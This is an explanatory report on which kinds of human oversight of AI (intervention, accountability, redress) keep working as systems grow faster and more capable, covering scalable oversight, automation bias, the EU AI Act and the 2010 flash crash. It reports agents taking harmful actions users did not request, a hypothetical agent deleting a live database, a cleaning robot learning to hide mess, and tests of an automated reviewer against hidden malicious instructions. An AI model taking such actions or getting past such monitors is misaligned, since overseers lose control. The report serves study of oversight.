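# Which kinds of human oversight of AI scale: intervention, accountability and redress

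## Three meanings of human oversight and four pressures on them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of having people check what AI systems do and put things right when the systems go wrong. The term appears in legislation, company policies and technical research, and the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. People use the term for different arrangements, such as an employee with a stop button, a regulator who can fine a company, or a customer's right to appeal. These arrangements act at different times and through different people, so a change that defeats one may barely affect another. As AI systems become faster, more numerous and more capable, whether human oversight can keep up depends a good deal on which arrangement is meant.

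### One cancelled account

Suppose a phone company lets an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little step-by-step instruction) manage its customers' accounts. One night the agent matches an unpaid bill to the wrong customer, who has the same name as the one who owes it but has paid her own bill, and cancels her account. By morning she has no service, and in thirty days the company will give her number to someone else.

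Intervention means that a person approves, changes or stops a particular action before its effects are complete. The company could hold every cancellation until an employee approves it, or let cancellations run while an employee watches the queue and reverses the bad ones. Either way, the employee has to notice that the unpaid bill carries a different address. If she notices in time, the customer never learns of the mistake. Intervention can still help after some harm is done. An employee who spots the mistake on day ten can't undo ten days of missed calls, but she can still save the customer's number.

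An accountability structure requires an organisation to explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. That body, called the forum, may be a board, an auditor, a regulator or a court. Here a telecoms regulator might see complaints rising, demand the record of every cancellation over six months and find that the agent matches customers by name alone. It could then fine the company and order a change. This would happen long after the night in question and would concern the company's conduct across thousands of accounts, so the customer herself may get nothing from it. A company that publishes a yearly statement about its AI systems has not answered to a forum if nobody can question the statement or impose consequences.

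Redress, which some writers call recourse, means contesting a decision or harm after the fact and getting it reversed, repaired or compensated. The customer complains, someone with authority over the agent reads her file, and the company restores the account and pays for what she lost. She usually has to start the process herself, so she must know that something went wrong and where to complain. Redress can fully succeed for her while the agent keeps making the same mistake with other people.

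One institution can perform more than one of these functions. A court that awards the customer damages gives her redress, and the trial may also force the company to explain itself. A job title or the name of an office therefore isn't enough to tell which function someone performs.

### How published distinctions cut the field

Official language tends to emphasise intervention. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes human oversight in terms of a human operator's active involvement in monitoring, which fits the employee at the queue much better than the regulator or the complaints desk.

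Researchers have offered finer divisions, most of which cut across the three kinds. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report. In the systemic layer, a designer watches for drift (a gradual change in how well the model performs) and eventually retrains the model. In the compliance layer, a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining in response to patient reports.

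The real-time layer is intervention, but the other layers match less well. The systemic layer is more like maintenance. It can run without any accountability structure, since a designer who retrains a drifting model may owe nobody an explanation. The compliance officer comes closer to being a forum, but as an employee she often can't make her hospital face consequences. No layer is dedicated to redress. Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by the reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. "Severity" could be stretched to cover a refund, but the patient in their example appears only as a source of reports.

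Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, mainly distinguish between control and oversight. Control is operational, takes place before or during a system's operation, and aims to prevent failure. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it works through detection, repair and incentives. By these definitions, the employee who approves cancellations exercises control, and so does a software rule with no person present. They group appeals to a human reviewer, liability for harm, and the patching of incorrect decisions under "remedial" oversight, but these have different effects for the phone customer. An appeal restores her account, while a software patch protects the next customer and may do nothing for her. Liability can provide both redress and accountability, since it can compensate her and make the company answer for the harm. Citing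 Goldenfein, Manheim and Homewood add that legal oversight sometimes requires a human who is accountable as well as involved.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, instead classifies oversight by whether a person could have changed the system's initial output. A doctor who weighs an AI diagnosis before deciding on treatment has a "constitutive" role because she could have changed the diagnosis. Laux calls reviews, audits and appeals "corrective" because they come later. That class is too wide for this report, since an audit of the phone company might find the name-matching fault but leave the customer without a phone, while her appeal might restore the phone without fixing the fault.

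*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop" by their causal role in a decision. A person in the loop must contribute before the process can yield a decision. A person on the loop can prevent, modify or override decisions that the system makes by default. An employee who approves each cancellation is in the loop, while one who watches the queue is on the loop. Both roles are forms of intervention, but if the employee is absent, no decisions are made in the first case and all of the system's decisions stand in the second.

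The 2023 and 2026 tests draw the boundary between constitutive and corrective oversight differently. An employee who halts a cancellation at the last second is constitutive on the 2023 test, because she has changed the initial output, but corrective on the 2026 test, because the agent would have gone ahead without her. In Baum and Laux's account, a person in the corrective role may watch live, read logs every day or week and adjust the system's future behaviour, or set limits before it runs and revise them with experience. Only someone watching live can stop the decision at hand. Reading logs gives the customer no redress, and it becomes part of an accountability structure only if someone can question the company about what the logs contain. Limits set beforehand differ from both, because people choose the rule and software enforces it when nobody is watching.

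These schemes classify oversight mainly by timing, causal position or level in an organisation. None of these criteria determines who can start a mechanism or who benefits from it. The threefold division takes both into account, since an operator starts an intervention, a forum calls an organisation to account, and the person harmed seeks redress. However, it excludes routine engineering repair unless somebody has to answer for that repair.

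### What oversight is for

Human oversight has purposes besides the most obvious one, preventing error. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find three arguments in the literature linking oversight to fairness. People may catch errors and bias. They can bear responsibility, which an AI system cannot do because it has no legal personality. They can also bring empathy to a decision. In the paper's example of empathy, a teacher talks to a student who keeps underperforming, learns of a disability or of siblings who need care, and offers a later deadline or a different assessment. A grading system that applied its standards consistently would have treated the student badly without making a mistake in the ordinary sense.

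Human oversight has at least three distinct purposes: preventing error, establishing who is responsible and respecting the person affected. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles a lawmaker might want a human to fill. Besides correcting mistakes, a person may be there to protect someone's dignity, take the blame, slow down automated decisions or keep a job. They point out that some of these roles have nothing to do with accuracy, and that a regulator might knowingly accept worse performance for the sake of another value.

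A mechanism can therefore succeed at one purpose and fail at another. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, where having a human in command gave the Navy someone to blame but gave the ship little protection. The collision killed ten sailors and injured forty-eight. The ship's new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode, not knowing that this removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

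Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to judge whether the charge against the captain located responsibility correctly. An effective overseer needs four things: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The first three are jointly sufficient for moral responsibility. If that is right, an effective overseer is always a responsible one, so in the ideal case the person placed to prevent an error is also responsible for it. This no longer holds when an institution assigns responsibility to someone who lacks the power or the knowledge. The captain lacked at least the knowledge, so the charge put responsibility on the wrong person, or at least too much of it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns of the same "scapegoating" in AI systems,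 where failures are often outside the human's control.

Respect for the person affected is also distinct from the other two. Suppose a different phone customer really has not paid. She appeals, and an employee hears her out, explains the reasons and upholds the cancellation. Her appeal has corrected no error and identified no one at fault, but she has had a hearing from someone who could have decided otherwise. A software cap on the number of cancellations per hour might prevent a great deal of harm, but it would not give any customer a hearing.

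### Speed, volume, competence and irreversibility

Four pressures bear on all of these arrangements, though unequally.

Speed is a comparison of two intervals. Manheim and Homewood describe a mismatch in which harm arrives sooner than a person can understand and react. Put as a condition, intervention by a person can work only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is complete.

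A car's fuel injection is far too fast to meet this condition, and nobody proposes to supervise it by hand. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car in which the human confirms lane changes and can override the route, but can't correct emergency braking as it happens. At most, the human can adjust the braking's sensitivity beforehand. Appeals and regulatory inquiries start after the event, so the system's speed hardly affects them.

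Volume is the number of actions relative to the attention available to check them. If the phone company's agent takes 50,000 actions a day and a careful check takes two minutes, one employee working eight hours can check 240, so the company needs about 208 people doing nothing else. Volume and speed often occur together, but they need different remedies. Adding staff can deal with volume, at a cost, but it doesn't help when the harm is complete within a second.

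The competence gap is the difference between what a system can do and what its overseer can reliably judge. Crootof and colleagues note the near-paradox of asking people to monitor systems meant to improve on human performance. Manheim and Homewood give the example of language models changing code in complex software, where even the active developers often do not understand what a change will do. They also distinguish between missing a fault because the overseer is fallible and missing it because she lacks the understanding needed to find that type of fault. Further review helps in the first case, but not in the second if the new reviewer lacks the same understanding.

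Irreversibility is the degree to which a harm cannot be undone. Banks can reverse some fraudulent payments, so late detection of those is tolerable. The phone customer can recover her account within thirty days, but after that she may not be able to recover her number, and no complaints process can restore a call she missed from a hospital. This pressure weakens redress most. A regulator can still punish the company and prevent a repetition. Intervention becomes more valuable because it is the only one of the three that can spare this customer the harm.

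Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for human oversight, and three of the pressures each undermine one of them. Speed takes away the overseer's causal power, and the competence gap takes away her knowledge. Volume wears down her attention, which they count under self-control; their example is a job watching autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Irreversibility undermines none of the conditions but makes every lapse more serious. In practice the pressures combine. For systems made of many interacting AI agents, Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible.

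A mechanism scales with respect to one of these pressures if it keeps its effect as the pressure grows, at a cost that someone can bear. If the phone company's agent doubles its activity, the company can keep the effect by hiring another 208 checkers, which might be sensible for bank transfers but absurd for free email accounts. Or it can keep its current staff and cut each check to one minute. Every action is then still checked at the same cost, but the checks may no longer catch much. The effect must also be judged against a stated purpose, because an appeals desk may go on treating people decently long after it has stopped affecting the error rate.

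### Two definitions of scalable oversight

AI researchers have their own term, "scalable oversight", and it carries two standard definitions that respond to different pressures.

The original sense of scalable oversight comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It is the problem of securing safe behaviour when the true objective takes too many resources to evaluate often. In the paper's running example, the designers of an office-cleaning robot would ideally train it on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designers rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may learn to hide the mess. One suggested approach is to let the system see its real reward in only a small fraction of episodes and learn which easily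 checked signals predict it. The user can recognise a clean office but doesn't have time to inspect it for every training example, so the problem is, in the terms above, one of volume.

Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The paper uses "supervision" to mean labels, reward signals or critiques that stay reliable once models pass roughly human-level performance. This definition shifts the focus to the gap in competence, since a supervisor with unlimited time might still be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses the term more narrowly for the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, and its definition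 does not mention humans.

Neither standard definition specifies intervention, accountability or redress. Labels and rewards shape a model during training, before it acts on anyone's account, so by themselves they can't stop a particular cancellation or oblige a company to explain it. But a reliable critique of an agent's work could help the employee at the queue, the regulator's auditor or the person deciding an appeal. Amodei and colleagues do make one link to intervention. They note that if a learning system's risky actions are checked with a human, there may be too many to check or they may happen too fast to judge, and they treat this as the same scalable oversight problem.

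Acting on a judgement is separate from making it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the question of how a human overseer should respond when a system trained with scalable oversight appears to be misbehaving. The system may be faulty, or it may be doing good work that she can't follow. Even if better training methods help her tell which, someone still has to give her the authority to stop the system.

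## Approving and stopping an AI system in real time

A person with the authority to stop an AI system must notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide to step in, and act, all before the harm is complete.

Suppose a coding agent starts deleting a live customer database and needs 40 seconds to finish. The engineer on duty sees the command after 10 seconds, takes 20 to work out that this isn't the test copy, hesitates for 10, and needs 5 to halt the agent, so she is five seconds too late. Even an instant stop button wouldn't have helped, because noticing, understanding and deciding took all 40 seconds. The company would gain most from a display that clearly showed which database the agent was touching.

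If the agent needs approval before it acts, the harm can't begin while the engineer is deciding, and a slow decision only delays the action. That delay is fine for a software update, but it makes advance approval useless for emergency braking, where delay itself causes harm.

Any of the four steps can fail. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) collects cases in which people had the oversight role but couldn't perform it. In Arizona in 2018, the safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching a television show on her phone when the car struck and killed a pedestrian. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX didn't understand why an automatic system kept pushing the nose down, and struggled to override it. In Poland, employment advisers could override a program that sorted job seekers into three groups, but some of their managers discouraged or forbade it. When the UK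 exams regulator used an algorithm to grade students in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

### How many actions people can check

The timing condition concerns a single action. When there are many, the number of reviews that people can get through matters as well. If m reviewers each take t minutes per review, they complete at most 60m/t reviews an hour. If the AI systems take L actions an hour, then

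share of actions reviewed ≤ 60m / (L × t),

up to a maximum of 100%.

One hundred agents that each take 60 actions an hour produce 6,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each action can check 30 an hour, or 0.5% of the total. Checking every action would take 200 reviewers working without breaks. A company with ten reviewers could properly check 5% of the actions.

The company could send people the cases most likely to be wrong, rather than pick those few at random. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked out how much review this would take for audits of patient records. An agent had to answer a question, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and state how confident it was. They ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases and looked for the rule for accepting some answers and passing the rest to a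 clinician that required the least human review. Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%.

The number of reviewers a system needs therefore depends both on its accuracy and on whether anyone can tell in advance which answers are bad. The saving is real, but the modest target leaves almost one case in four wrong. The method also takes a model of the human reviewer as an input, so it can't show how well real reviewers would do.

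### What reviewers catch

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested this on its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent used to ask the user's permission before each action. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, an automated reviewer checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) sets out the evidence for the change.

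The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

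The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved. It missed 116, of which people blocked only 6, or about 5%. Adding human review to the automated check on every command would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. A human second opinion is most useful when people and software make different mistakes, but here people also missed most of the commands that the software missed.

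The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Researchers call this kind of decline approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many actions in a row stop paying attention to them. But fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, because testers let through about five in six even early on.

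Anthropic's data from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users refuse only 3% of permission prompts, but this doesn't prove they are careless, because a careful reviewer would also refuse very few if nearly all commands are safe. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users refuse 39%. Many of those refusals may express a preference for another approach rather than alarm, but they suggest that people will say no when the question seems worth their attention. About 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

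Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and because an AI model graded the harm. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates for all use.

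The automated reviewer has also been tested against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test, the firm Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence for the reviewer's effectiveness, because only 0.09% of such attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code falls back on manual approval, which performed badly in the experiment.

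### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells Claude Code, and an agent that rarely stops to ask is a more attractive product. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). It also chose which tests to run and publish. However, the results are unflattering to Anthropic, because it had relied on permission prompts as its default safeguard.

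The testers' situation also differed from an ordinary user's, and it is hard to say which way this biases the result. They worked in an environment built for the study, where deleting a file harmed no one. A developer working on her own project has more reason to be careful and knows better which commands are out of place. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert, and most had not spent months clicking "yes" on the same prompt. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and real ones may be much harder to recognise.

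The 13.6% detection rate applies to people approving a stream of mostly routine commands, one at a time, in the middle of other work, not to human oversight in general. Their detection rate could be several times higher in real use and still be well below the automated check's 89%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### From approving to watching

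Experienced users seem to move away from approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code behind them let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Over the same sort of span, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

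Anthropic interprets this as users changing their strategy as they gain experience. New users approve every step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company therefore argues that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action.

The data fit that reading, but they don't show that watching makes anyone safer. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. These are largely ordinary ways of steering a task, and someone who is good at steering may still miss a dangerous command. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions however closely the user watches.

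Watching also depends on timing. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026, and few people will follow every step of those. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats both figures as upper bounds. People were least involved in the most complex tasks, which are the hardest to check, partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

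Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run code and test it before release. In medicine or law, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it.

### When the system is better than its overseer

An alert overseer with plenty of time may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In another experiment, with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations led to worse choices when they came with simple, readable explanations, which can make a bad answer more convincing.

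People defer to machines that are wrong, but they also overrule machines that are right. The broadest evidence on both errors together comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average performance in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever performed better (g = −0.23).

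The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI system, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI system was better, adding a person made the results worse than the system's own (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, an arrangement also found in many oversight rules.

One experiment in the collection shows both outcomes with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI system was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI system. If so, as the competence gap grows, an overseer makes worse judgements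 of her own and also gets worse at knowing when to rely on them.

These experiments mostly predate today's generative AI, but newer ones show much the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code studies of generative systems, and by October had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the effect sizes allow the second comparison. The AI agents may have miscoded some studies, and the human audits were small. Results were better where people and AI divided the work. Gains over people working alone were larger where the AI gave explanations, which had made no significant difference in the older experiments. Both results are associations and do not establish causation.

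Still, a reviewer who wrongly overrules the system ten times on small matters but prevents one disaster may be well worth having, even if she lowers its measured accuracy. Pooled averages can't show how often that happens. The Anthropic experiment comes closer to testing it because it counted only dangerous commands, and the people in it did badly.

### Losing the skill to oversee

Supervising a machine that outperforms its supervisor was a problem before modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate the parts of a job that they can and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. They also ask the operator to check that the automatic system is working, although they installed it because it does the job better. The operator can't follow the system's calculations as they happen, so can only judge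 whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote, in a passage that the EDPS quotes, that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

Operators also lose skill over time. The better the automation, the less often they do the work themselves, so they are out of practice when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents similarly erodes the abilities that oversight needs, such as critical judgement, knowledge of the task and a sense of what the system is currently doing. Users of agents also want the work finished, even though they are supposed to be looking for reasons to stop it.

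Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop. Developers often use human approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever plans are fluent and easy to skim, training may favour such plans, which are harder to scrutinise.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Agents differ from search engines because the user has to authorise actions, often in the middle of a long plan, rather than judge a page of results, but this doesn't show that people can't adapt. Much of the evidence for skill loss comes from self-reports and from studies of AI use in general, such as one that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. This evidence is better support for the claim that leaning on AI can dull a skill than for the stronger claim that overseeing AI does so.

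A randomised trial reported in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gives firmer evidence on a narrower point. Software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those who had the assistant understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at reading and debugging code that used it, which is much of what a person overseeing a coding agent has to do. The trial studied people acquiring a skill, so it can't show how quickly experts lose one. Some ways of using the assistant went with better learning than others, but the trial didn't randomise how participants used it, so those habits may protect learning or stronger learners may adopt them.

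Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for reviewers' limited attention. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic did something similar with its testers, and the method would let a company measure its own reviewers' detection rate instead of assuming one. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting records could easily be used for workplace surveillance.

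### What the EU's AI Act requires

Lawmakers have written human oversight into law despite these difficulties. The main example is the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. How much of this a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context.

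When an AI system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to each confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This rule is the closest Article 14 comes to requiring a person to approve every action, and the law allows exceptions to it for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The article also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not help much, since automation bias has persisted in experiments even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. The article also does not directly address the capacity problem. A stop button satisfies its wording even if one person has to watch a thousand systems, unless regulators interpret "effectively" and "commensurate with the risks"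 as limiting that person's load.

Under an amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026, the requirement will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028. Most systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

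### Green's criticism and the best case for a person

The most thorough criticism of such mandates, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), predates the Act and examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

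Green argues that none of these formulas provides the protection it is meant to. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone to rubber-stamp them. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and the evidence is discouraging. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode their risk-assessment software, but frequently to detain defendants it had recommended for release. No policy defined "meaningful" oversight, and its usual components, such as explanations of the algorithm, haven't reliably helped people catch mistakes.

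Green also argues that, even if reviewers were better at their job, mandatory oversight could make a bad system look safe enough to adopt and give people someone to blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds that those who chose and supplied the system were mainly responsible. Under Green's proposal, agencies would have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

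However, staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, as Green acknowledges. Much of the research in the survey also concerns predictions such as risk scores, where the person often has little information that the algorithm lacks.

The case for keeping a person in the decision is strongest when choices are rare, slow and grave, such as whether to take a child into care. Suppose an office faces one such decision per eight-hour day and a reviewer spends two hours on it. In the capacity formula, L is 1/8 and t is 120, so a single reviewer has four times the capacity the office needs. Nothing irreversible happens while she thinks, and two hours of her time is a small burden compared with the harm of a mistake.

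Approval fatigue is also less of a threat if grave decisions reach the reviewer separately from routine ones, because she then knows that every file could separate a family. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were also rare and grave, but they were mixed in with harmless ones that looked much the same, so a reviewer could meet one after clicking through dozens of prompts.

Green's judges are the hardest evidence for this view to explain. They had legal authority and a serious question to decide, yet many used their discretion badly, often treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Having time and taking a decision seriously make good judgement possible but don't guarantee it. The reviewer also has to add something the system lacks. A social worker who has visited the home knows things that aren't in any database, so she may be more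 like the people classifying birds than those guessing at hotel reviews. If she only reads the algorithm's summary, she has little basis for disagreeing with it.

It probably helps if the reviewer records her own view before she sees the system's. Green favours this, as do Mitchell and colleagues, and experiments suggest that it can improve joint decisions. Keeping a person in the process may also be worthwhile because a family deserves a hearing from someone who can change the outcome, regardless of the effect on the error rate. But an agency that keeps her there to catch mistakes can test whether she does by including cases with known errors, and if she misses most of them, her approval is no reason to trust the system.

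## Limits set in advance and automatic stops

When harm is complete before anyone can react, people can still keep some control through a preset limit, a rule they choose in advance and software enforces while the system runs. Their reaction time then matters much less, because they have already done most of the thinking. However, whoever sets the limit must judge a whole class of actions without seeing any of them.

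Suppose the phone company's agent normally cancels about 30 accounts an hour, and a manager decides that it must stop at 60. Software counts the cancellations and holds any beyond the sixtieth in an hour. An employee then finds out why there are so many and decides when the agent may start again.

Each of these steps can go wrong. The cap would stop a runaway agent, but it wouldn't help the customer whose namesake hadn't paid, because her cancellation was a single mistake on an ordinary night. A rule that held every cancellation with mismatched addresses would have caught it, but only if someone had anticipated that mistake. A threshold of 35 would halt the agent on any busy night, and one of 500 would let hundreds of people lose their service before stopping it. Stopping must also be safe. Holding a cancellation does little harm, but a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger.

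Restarting a system after a stop is easy to overlook. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes truck drivers who switch off a braking assistant because it reacts badly to cars joining the motorway, then sometimes forget to switch it back on. Herrmann suggests a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it resumes and signals that it is on again. People also tend to avoid using an emergency stop if restarting is slow and costly.

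### The crash of May 2010

Financial markets have long used automatic stops, and the crash of 6 May 2010 tested several of them at once. US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their first account of the crash that month in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

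Markets were already down on worries about European debt when, at about 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund manager's program began selling E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500 share index. The order was for 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which summarizes the regulators' final report.

The program followed a rule that people had set in advance, but the rule tied sales to the wrong quantity, trading volume, and ignored price and time. The fund's sales averaged about 9% of the volume, which is roughly 900 contracts in a minute when 10,000 change hands and 4,500 when 50,000 do. That afternoon, high-frequency traders were passing contracts back and forth among themselves for lack of other buyers, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* recounts, so high volume was not a sign of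 many willing buyers. The E-mini fell by about 3% in the four minutes to the end of 2:44.

A trader watching this had at most a few minutes to work out whether the cause was bad news, someone's mistake or a fault in her own data, while regulators took almost five months to settle on an explanation.

At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The software checks whether the orders about to be triggered would move the price outside a range of six points either way, which was just over half a percent at the time. This lets it pause trading before a chain of sales causes losses.

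Trading resumed near 1,056.50 points, and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes, according to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange. CME Group credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. It has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the timing supports it, and the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery didn't depend on that seller stopping. Still, we can't tell from one event what would have happened without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that the regulators' advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

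Individual shares fared worse, partly because the exchanges hadn't coordinated their stops. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders could go to other exchanges. According to CME Group, shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had resumed. Some people told the regulators' staff that the slowdown had made matters worse by driving orders elsewhere, while others thought it had given buyers time to arrive.

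Trading firms' own safety thresholds added to the problem. WatersTechnology reported that many firms held back from trading when these tripped, so a stop that protected one firm also removed a potential buyer from the market. The market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large fall, never tripped, according to extracts from the final report in Benzinga's *SEC Report*.

Afterwards, the exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 price. Someone whose $40 share had sold for $15 got it back, while someone who had sold at $17 took the loss. This redress was possible because an exchange records both sides of a trade and can undo it. But the exchanges chose the 60% cutoff after the event, and CME Group called for uniform standards set in advance.

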